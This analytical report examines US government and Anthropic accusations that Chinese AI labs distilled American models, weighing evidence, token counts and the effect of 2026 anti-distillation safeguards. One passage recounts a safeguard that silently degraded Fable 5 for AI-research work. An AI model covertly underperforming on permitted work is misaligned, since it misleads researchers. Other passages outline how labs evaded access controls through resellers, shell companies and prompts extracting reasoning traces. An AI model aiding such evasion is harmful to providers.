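The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

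The total is plausible. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted by February averaged 1,000 tokens each, they alone would come to 16 billion tokens. But the agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, without giving the number of accounts or queries.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. According to public release dates, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out. The table compares ten of the twelve with DeepSeek's later releases.

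| Models in the agencies' DeepSeek entry | Public release | DeepSeek's next main release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
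| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 5 and 7, 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although the first could mean the older GPT-4o mini.

Later versions resolve some of the problem. If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, each American model came out before some DeepSeek model that could have learned from it. DeepSeek could have used the Gemini previews to train the R1 update, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions developers who suspected this at the time. But no version of R1 could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the last R1 update preceded both. A campaign that ended by mid-2025 also could not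 have targeted Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had not yet released it. The agencies either gave the wrong end date or attached later evidence to an earlier campaign.

Of the models on the list, the original R1 could have learned only from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. The agencies did not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was the obvious teacher for a rival reasoning model in late 2024. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but Nolan noted that its step-by-step answers might still have helped train a competitor. The list therefore provides little evidence of how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that started the dispute.

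The Moonshot entry has a different problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could download and distill without opening an account, hiding its identity or breaking a contract. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been an odd choice of model to distill for software engineering in 2025. Analysts may have listed every American model named in their material without checking how Moonshot had obtained each one's outputs.

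The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's published account offers little support for this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report Anthropic published the same month, says that the distillation campaigns the company had attributed since February targeted its Opus-class models. It says that only one distillation case involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish, since the company presented its cases as examples. If they had none, their claim about Moonshot and Fable, the most politically important in the advisory, is wrong.

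Given these errors, readers should not treat the lists of models as reliable, and the agencies' names on the cover are not enough to establish that the details are correct. The errors do not show that the six companies are innocent.

### Anthropic's seven companies

Anthropic's September report attributed campaigns to seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The government's list of six is the same except that it has StepFun in place of Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave numbers for five of the seven.

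| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Anthropic attributed to it in February. Campaigns may have grown that much, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, so some of the increase may be activity it would previously have missed.

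The totals are not counts of training examples. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests, mostly to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude for its own engineering as well as for distillation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It sent almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training.

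That forwarding makes such activity hard for a provider to spot. Moonshot's requests passed through 5,380 accounts and averaged about 56 per account over ten days, fewer than many ordinary customers send. Alibaba, by contrast, sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Coding software can send requests at that rate too, so the stronger evidence is that the requests repeatedly carried a fixed instruction to write out Claude's reasoning.

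Anthropic's September report also said that Alibaba had used the answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In January 2025, OpenAI could not see what happened to the answers after they were collected. Anthropic did not explain how it knew, but some of the accused companies gave Claude access to their development work. SenseTime's staff, for example, had Claude write their distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic kept and read requests like those, it would have seen how a developer used the data.

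Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because the companies it accuses sell cheaper competing models. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and in February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for them. These interests are a reason to want outsiders to examine its records. But Anthropic also repeatedly disclosed that its own defences had failed, including when operators returned after bans. These admissions make it less likely that the company made up the accusations, though it could still be mistaken about who was behind an account.

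### Replies from Beijing and the companies

In the statements quoted here, Chinese officials reject the accusations without addressing the accounts or the queries. After the April memo, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, according to O'Brien. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims of theft "deliberate attacks" on Chinese progress. In September, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to stop "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026), carried by BNN Bloomberg.

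Chinese officials took a more conditional position in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where conduct did constitute theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. A US official described the Chinese reply to Reuters, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to the news agency.

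The companies have mostly said nothing to reporters. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about the State Department cable, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November. Their silence doesn't show that Anthropic's claims are true, but no company has publicly answered the specific claims or offered another explanation for metadata that matched its senior staff.

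Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) offers a longer rebuttal. It argues that training on a stronger model's answers is common everywhere, and cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two American research models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It accuses Americans of a double standard for calling the same practice theft when Chinese companies do it.

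The precedents show that distillation is normal, which Anthropic and Kratsios had already conceded. The precedents don't address the charge about false accounts. In Fudan's other example, the maker of the American coding tool Cursor took the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained them further, which is not distillation. The company was slow to disclose this, but it did not need to bypass anyone's access controls to get the weights.

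### Chinese papers as evidence of collection

The best evidence of collection comes from Chinese developers themselves. The 300-odd documents that Reuters reviewed include academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. In November, Reuters concluded from them that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it and had specialists preparing the training material.

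Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong project with OpenAI's o1, the review includes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents that worked on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such work.

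Alibaba's own researchers published that they had trained models on the outputs of American models, and they named the teacher model. The evidence in Alibaba's case therefore does not depend on an American accuser. Beijing's blanket denials are hard to accept if they mean that no such collection took place. The disclosure also makes the practice look less like a secret programme, since people who believe they are stealing do not usually publish their methods in a journal.

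The documents show much less about how the researchers gained access. A paper can name GPT-4o as the source of its data without recording who owned the account, where the queries came from or whether the provider had agreed. Because OpenAI's terms limit such training, the papers raise the question of whether the researchers had permission, but they are not evidence of thousands of false identities. The documented projects are also much smaller. The o1 project used 10,750 training examples, while Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

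The evidence of collection is therefore strong for the industry as a whole and for Alibaba. The public still depends on the accusers' claims about the size of any one company's campaign.

### How good the evidence of disguise is

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If a Chinese lab made millions of requests to Claude, it almost certainly went through someone else or used another identity. Evidence connecting Claude traffic to a Chinese lab therefore also supports much of the claim that the lab disguised its access.

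The company can see directly when accounts use stolen payment cards or other customers' keys, and when thousands of accounts behave alike. It has more difficulty establishing who is behind them, because resellers pool many customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that separating unauthorized distillation from legitimate use was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

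Several accusers agree, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had masked their access eleven days before Anthropic published its findings, and the two companies describe resellers similarly. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. Sharing helps them catch a developer that spreads its requests across several providers, but it also means that when two companies name the same lab in the second half of 2026, one may be relying partly on the other's attribution.

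The accused companies also acted in different ways. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that hid its connection to MiniMax and offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. If that is accurate, MiniMax deliberately concealed its role. SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of such logs may know where they came from, but it need not have opened a false account itself.

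Together, the evidence makes a credible case against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, which Anthropic accused on specific grounds. The case against StepFun is much weaker because it rests on the September advisory, whose lists contain the errors described above. An independent examiner with access to the providers' logs could settle much of the dispute without publishing customers' data or details of how the providers detect abuse.

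### What the Chinese government knew

The three security agencies used the cautious words "likely" and "awareness", and did not write that Beijing had ordered or paid for the campaigns. Even so, their claim about Beijing has the least public evidence behind it.

China's government promotes distillation. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation, as part of an effort to spread AI through the economy. But Reuters found that Chinese government documents "do not instruct companies to distil American models". A factory could follow the policy by distilling a large Chinese model such as Qwen into a small one for quality control.

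Chinese officials could also have learned of the practice from their own country's research papers. From April 2026 they knew at least that Washington was making the accusation, because the State Department had prepared a demarche and American officials raised the matter again in Chengdu. If "awareness" means only this, the claim is almost certainly true and not very damaging. But the agencies appear to have meant that the government knew of the campaigns while they were under way, perhaps as early as 2024. Their summary and attribution sections assert this without giving grounds.

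Google's February report offers a small piece of evidence against a state operation. During 2025, its analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups they track, and they attributed the extraction attempts to companies and researchers. A government could still have quietly encouraged private companies.

Anthropic's findings about forwarded requests also make close state supervision seem less likely. Moonshot sent Claude camera footage data from Chengdu that a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted for analysis believing that Kimi would process it. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. In both cases, the labs sent sensitive Chinese security data to an American company. Officials may have known that the labs were collecting Claude's answers without knowing that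 they were forwarding this data, but a government overseeing the campaigns closely would have had a strong reason to stop the forwarding.

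## How much of China's progress distillation explains

Proof that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs does not show how much those outputs helped them. US officials have described distillation as the core of Chinese AI development and the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Anthropic argues in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation lets companies "mimic frontier capabilities for a fraction of the development time and cost".

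Several people who want to stop covert distillation doubt that it matters so much to China's progress. Fedasiuk favours sanctions on labs that commit fraud, but expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained the model on its own attempts, and credits Moonshot's own research for its work on swarms of cooperating agents. Toner told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, and that public information did not show how large its role was. Nathan Lambert co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and helps build the open Olmo models. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he examined Anthropic's February figures and would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the later stages of Chinese labs' training.

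Almost everyone in the debate accepts that distillation helps. They disagree about how good Kimi K3 would be, and when it would have appeared, if Moonshot had never queried Claude. No outsider can run that comparison. The indirect evidence suggests that distillation is a substantial shortcut, perhaps equivalent to having several times more computing power, but gives little support for calling it the main cause of China's progress.

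### Sixteen million exchanges, counted in tokens

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then make it useful through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They use distilled answers mostly for fine-tuning.

Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in February. Suppose each one contained 2,000 tokens of usable text:

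16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32,000,000,000 tokens

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says the model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 32 billion tokens from the exchanges with Claude would be about 0.2% of that. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples to distill R1 into smaller models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that those samples had around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. The Claude exchanges would be eight times as large.

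Other post-training datasets give similar results. Lambert reports that the one his team used for Olmo 3 has 20 billion tokens. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, gives the figures for OpenThoughts 3 and Tülu 3.

| Training data | Approximate tokens | 32 billion tokens in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 0.2% of the size |
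| Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 20 billion | 1.6 times the size |
| OpenThoughts 3, reasoning examples | 10 billion | 3.2 times the size |
| DeepSeek's R1 samples | 4 billion | 8 times the size |
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 500 million | 64 times the size |

Fine-tuning needs less data than pretraining because it builds on what the model has already learned. During pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages from scratch, mostly from text that nobody wrote for that purpose. It then needs examples of how to use this knowledge, such as how to divide a programming job into steps or recover after a failed test. A few billion tokens of good examples can change its behaviour a great deal.

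The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be too low. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Even that is only 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining text. Long exchanges are common when a model works as a coding agent, but agent software usually resends the earlier steps with every new request, so adding up whole exchanges would count the same text many times. Developers also discard many replies and use others to clean or grade data they already have.

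The number of exchanges attributed to each company also varies widely. At the assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek come to 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's own R1 samples. Lambert guessed that a small team was experimenting and expected a negligible effect on the company's next model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens, enough for a serious training effort. The 151 million that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to about 300 billion tokens, although Alibaba used some of those exchanges for ordinary engineering.

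Even a large collection of a teacher model's answers can be of little use for training another model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### What a student gains from a teacher's text

DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 offers a clearer measure, because DeepSeek published the results. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's samples and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI compares these scores:

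| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. One likely reason is that worked answers teach problem-solving methods better than they teach the broad knowledge that science questions require. Epoch estimated that, without distillation, a model would need several times as much pretraining to reach the same GPQA score and at least a hundred times as much to reach the same MATH score. Quoting only the MATH result would greatly exaggerate how much distillation helps a model in general.

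Epoch therefore looked for evidence across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had made improvements besides distillation, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit for distillation's contribution. Epoch also considered OpenAI's smaller "mini" models. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold but probably not tenfold, and it calls this guess weak.

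In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. If Epoch is right, distillation could make up for a good part of that difference, which is more than some sceptics allow. The Chinese companies would still have had to close the rest of the gap in other ways or accept it. Epoch's estimate is rough because one of its examples measures savings in data and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power.

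Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much reasoning traces help a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for training on summaries of the reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks. It also found that exact traces produced better students, and that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

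The 8.6-point difference in Anthropic's test measures how much more the student gained from full reasoning than from summaries. Measuring the full effect of distillation would also require the student's score before it trained on either. The summaries would have taught it almost nothing if it had started at 70%, but most of what it learned if it had started at 40%.

### Why reinforcement learning complicates the answer

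Lambert's main argument for a limited effect is that in reinforcement learning, the stage after fine-tuning, the student model has to generate its own attempts, and a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power at this stage, so a company still needs chips, suitable tasks and the software to run them at scale. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

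A small amount of distilled data can matter more than its share of the training suggests. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, a set of tests scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model solves such a task once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so it usually has no success to learn from. If imitating a teacher first raises its success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and this training can then improve the model further.

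Lambert accepts a version of this. He thinks distillation is probably most useful when a model enters a new area. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A company could get the same start from human-written solutions, easier practice tasks or an open model, but each would take more work or depend on a suitable source.

The strongest model is also often a poor choice of teacher. Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to improve their training data by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked best. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have taught Kimi K3. Fable 5's safeguards were already in public dispute by June 11, when Anthropic apologized for one of them, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later. That left time for some late fine-tuning, but not for Fable to shape much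 of the model. This timing is another reason to doubt that Fable data was as important to K3 as the September advisory suggested.

### Other explanations for the speed of Chinese companies

Distillation can narrow a gap between companies only if it helps the one behind more than the one ahead. American developers also distill other companies' models. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight ones. Chinese companies gain more from distilling other companies' models because the strongest ones belong to their American rivals, but the leading companies can distill their own unreleased models, which nobody else can query.

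Chinese companies can also copy ideas without collecting a model's outputs. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI introducing o1, and Epoch AI points out that just knowing such a model is possible encourages competitors to try to reproduce it. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers, and Toner adds that a valuable training method may fit in a few sentences. These routes would also let Chinese companies follow quickly, which officials attribute to distillation.

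Chinese companies still have to do research, even with copying of either kind. According to Epoch, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of the models they release. A company that could reproduce Claude from its answers would have little reason to run so many experiments.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distill because they lack good data. American labs can buy examples from firms that pay programmers and consultants to write and grade them, but China has no comparable industry. One team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. Labs inside large technology companies can instead use data from the rest of the business. Xu therefore expects that losing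 access to American models would be "a temporary setback" for some companies until a data industry grew to meet the demand.

Later accusations fit badly with part of that account. About four months after Anthropic's February post, Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any lab inside a large Chinese technology group. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it has reported and Xiaomi of a small one. A shortage of data may still explain why a company needs distillation, but companies with plenty of data evidently use it too.

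Xu and Lambert also suggest that dependence on American models may hold Chinese companies back. A lab that always imitates a stronger model may never develop the methods needed to overtake it, so cutting off its access could help the United States in the short term but hurt it later. This argument holds only if imitation crowds out original research, and heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu suggests that it hasn't done so there. An example from Lambert also suggests that a distilled model need not stay behind the model it learns from. Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic's distillation of Opus into Sonnet.

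### Looking for a teacher in a finished model

If outsiders could detect distillation in a finished model, they would not have to rely on the accusers' logs. Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested in July that the government could do this, saying it was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. Strictly, a watermark is a pattern that a company deliberately adds to its model's text, for example by slightly favouring certain words. Bessent may have meant that, or only that the Chinese models resembled American ones.

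Ordinary resemblance is easy to find, since a model trained on Claude's text learns some of Claude's habits and may call itself Claude. Lambert considers this a natural result of next-token training, because the name appears regularly in Claude's outputs. He thinks such models learned the habit from reasoning text that their developers got by circumventing the API's intended limits. But they may also have learned it from public web pages, as V3 may have learned to call itself ChatGPT.

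Another method, which its users call "slop forensics", compares the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and arranges the models in a family tree. Epoch AI notes that one interpretation of these trees is that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to training on those of Gemini. The author was unsure how much weight to give such evidence, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models had trained on DeepSeek's data. Two models can share a phrase because one was trained on the other's outputs, because both were trained on a third model's outputs, or because their developers collected the same web pages.

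Even proof that one model was derived from another would not show how much the teacher model contributed. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to create training examples for a small model that converts PDF files to plain text. The small model then converts a huge collection of documents, and the developer trains a new language model on the resulting text. GPT made the project easier, but the new model learned mainly from the documents, so it is hard to say whether it should be called a distilled copy of GPT.

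A convincing measurement of distillation's effect would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the suspected data and one without. Only the developer can easily train both. Stylistic evidence can be a reason to investigate, but it can't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic and OpenAI also object to distillation on safety grounds. Anthropic argued in February, and repeats on a help page, that a student model can gain capabilities without the original model's safeguards. The result depends on the training data, since a student trained on many of Claude's refusals might also learn some of its caution.

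Researchers can't tell from a released model's behaviour whether distillation caused it. If Kimi K3 answers a dangerous request that Claude would refuse, Moonshot may have distilled Claude's skill without its caution, done too little safety training of its own, or chosen a different standard. To separate these causes, a researcher would give two copies of one model the same safety training, then train one further on Claude's answers and the other on a similar amount of human-written material. Comparing how often the two refused the same dangerous requests would show whether distillation affects refusals differently from ordinary fine-tuning.

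The OpenAI comparison that O'Shei describes found that exact reasoning traces make a student model more capable at security work. That is a reason to protect the traces if the student's developer will add weak safeguards, but a more capable model does not necessarily refuse fewer requests.

### The defences of autumn 2026

From late August, American companies made their models' reasoning much harder to collect. If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, an effective cut in the supply of that reasoning should noticeably slow the progress. The change is therefore a natural experiment, though a very imperfect one.

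On October 12, Anthropic wrote that "early evidence" showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so any campaign it missed would make the fall look larger than it was.

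According to 许, Anthropic restricted access to Claude's stored reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which followed on November 20, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

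Student models can still learn from what remains visible. Anthropic's student scored 71.8% with summaries alone, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning would not mean a 99% fall in the benefit of distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some defences that seem effective immediately after distillation lose their effect once the student has trained further.

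The defences can also block honest users' requests. Anthropic put the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. If that rate applies to individual legitimate requests, a million of them could produce up to 1,000 wrongful blocks. If the classifiers also blocked a hypothetical 100 extraction attempts, up to ten of every eleven blocked requests would be legitimate. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24, including those blocked by mistake.

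Some developers have to update their software, and Anthropic's stopgap can significantly increase their token use in the meantime. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning in principle, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and because an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is about to do something destructive.

Secret defences would also risk misleading researchers, who could draw false conclusions about the model or their own work if they unknowingly received worse answers. In June, Anthropic apologized for a safeguard that, without telling users, made Fable 5 less useful for work on developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the decision to make the safeguard visible but wanted the company to drop that category of refusals altogether.

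Anthropic also loses revenue when it blocks distillers, because they are paying customers. It turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and acknowledged that the easiest course for a company is to do nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, so distillation's share is smaller. Anthropic urged other companies to adopt similar defences, since a distiller who can't use Claude will look for a model with weaker protection.

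### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On November 26, Reuters published the first report of an effect on Chinese companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not finished it. One of the two people who described the delay partly attributed it to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year.

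A person familiar with Moonshot likewise told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has since begun distilling models from those two companies. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters.

These reports are evidence that the labs were getting something of value from Claude and OpenAI's models. A slip of a month or two, partly due to the safeguards, would be consistent with Fedasiuk's prediction that progress would slow but not stop, and hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies can do little without American outputs. But the evidence about the safeguards' effect on Z.ai comes from one anonymous person, and companies often miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons. GLM-5.5's size may also have contributed to a delay, since it is about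 four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.ai based its previous release.

Chip limits make the effect harder to isolate. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, a week before the Reuters report. The rule can't explain why Z.ai was already behind earlier in the month, unless the company lost computing power in anticipation of it. It could explain much of any further delay, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

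Moonshot depends even more on chips abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. This forecast concerns the loss of computing power and does not measure how much distillation helped Moonshot.

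The two shortages also make each other worse. Lambert describes paid access to a strong model as a way to get more computing power, because the model's owner runs the chips that generate the training data. A company that loses that access can produce more data with its own models, but only if it has spare chips. The same safeguards might therefore delay a company with few chips by months and hardly affect one with many.

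Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta further weakens the experiment, which now shows what happens when a lab loses two of its preferred sources for distillation, while officials' claims are about a lab with none. Z.ai also kept working while its larger model was late. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

The next models could provide more informative evidence. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, so it is less exposed to the overseas rule than Moonshot. If its GLM-5.5 model is strong elsewhere but weak at the coding and agent tasks that Chinese labs had most often tried to learn from Claude, the loss of American reasoning traces would be a likely cause. If it falls equally short in all subjects, that would point more towards a lack of computing power.

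## July 2026: how a complaint about copying became a proposal to limit open models

Within eight days of Kimi K3's release on July 16, Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, White House science adviser Kratsios had accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and 25 companies had signed an open letter against restricting open models.

In 2025, officials considered several restrictions on Chinese models, mainly because of security concerns, but colleagues blocked them. The idea therefore did not begin with the accusation of copying. K3 revived it, and a day after the first press report about the renewed idea, Bessent threatened penalties for distillation. The restrictions and the penalties relied partly on the same legal tool, which made the two proposals hard to tell apart.

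### Kimi K3 and the markets, July 16–17

Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Claude Fable 5, then probably the strongest publicly available model. Independent testers placed K3 slightly behind Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
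|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.47 |

K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5, but only 9% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and twice as much as GLM-5.2, previously the best open model. Comparing list prices with Fable 5 alone also exaggerates the savings. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists output tokens at $15 per million for K3 and $50 per million for Fable 5.

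K3 did best at building web pages. Developers preferred it to every leading American model for that work on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 only tied Sol in Arena's broader text ranking, and warned that a few hours of demonstrations might make the model look better than it is.

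The timing surprised people more than the ranking. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for another six months.

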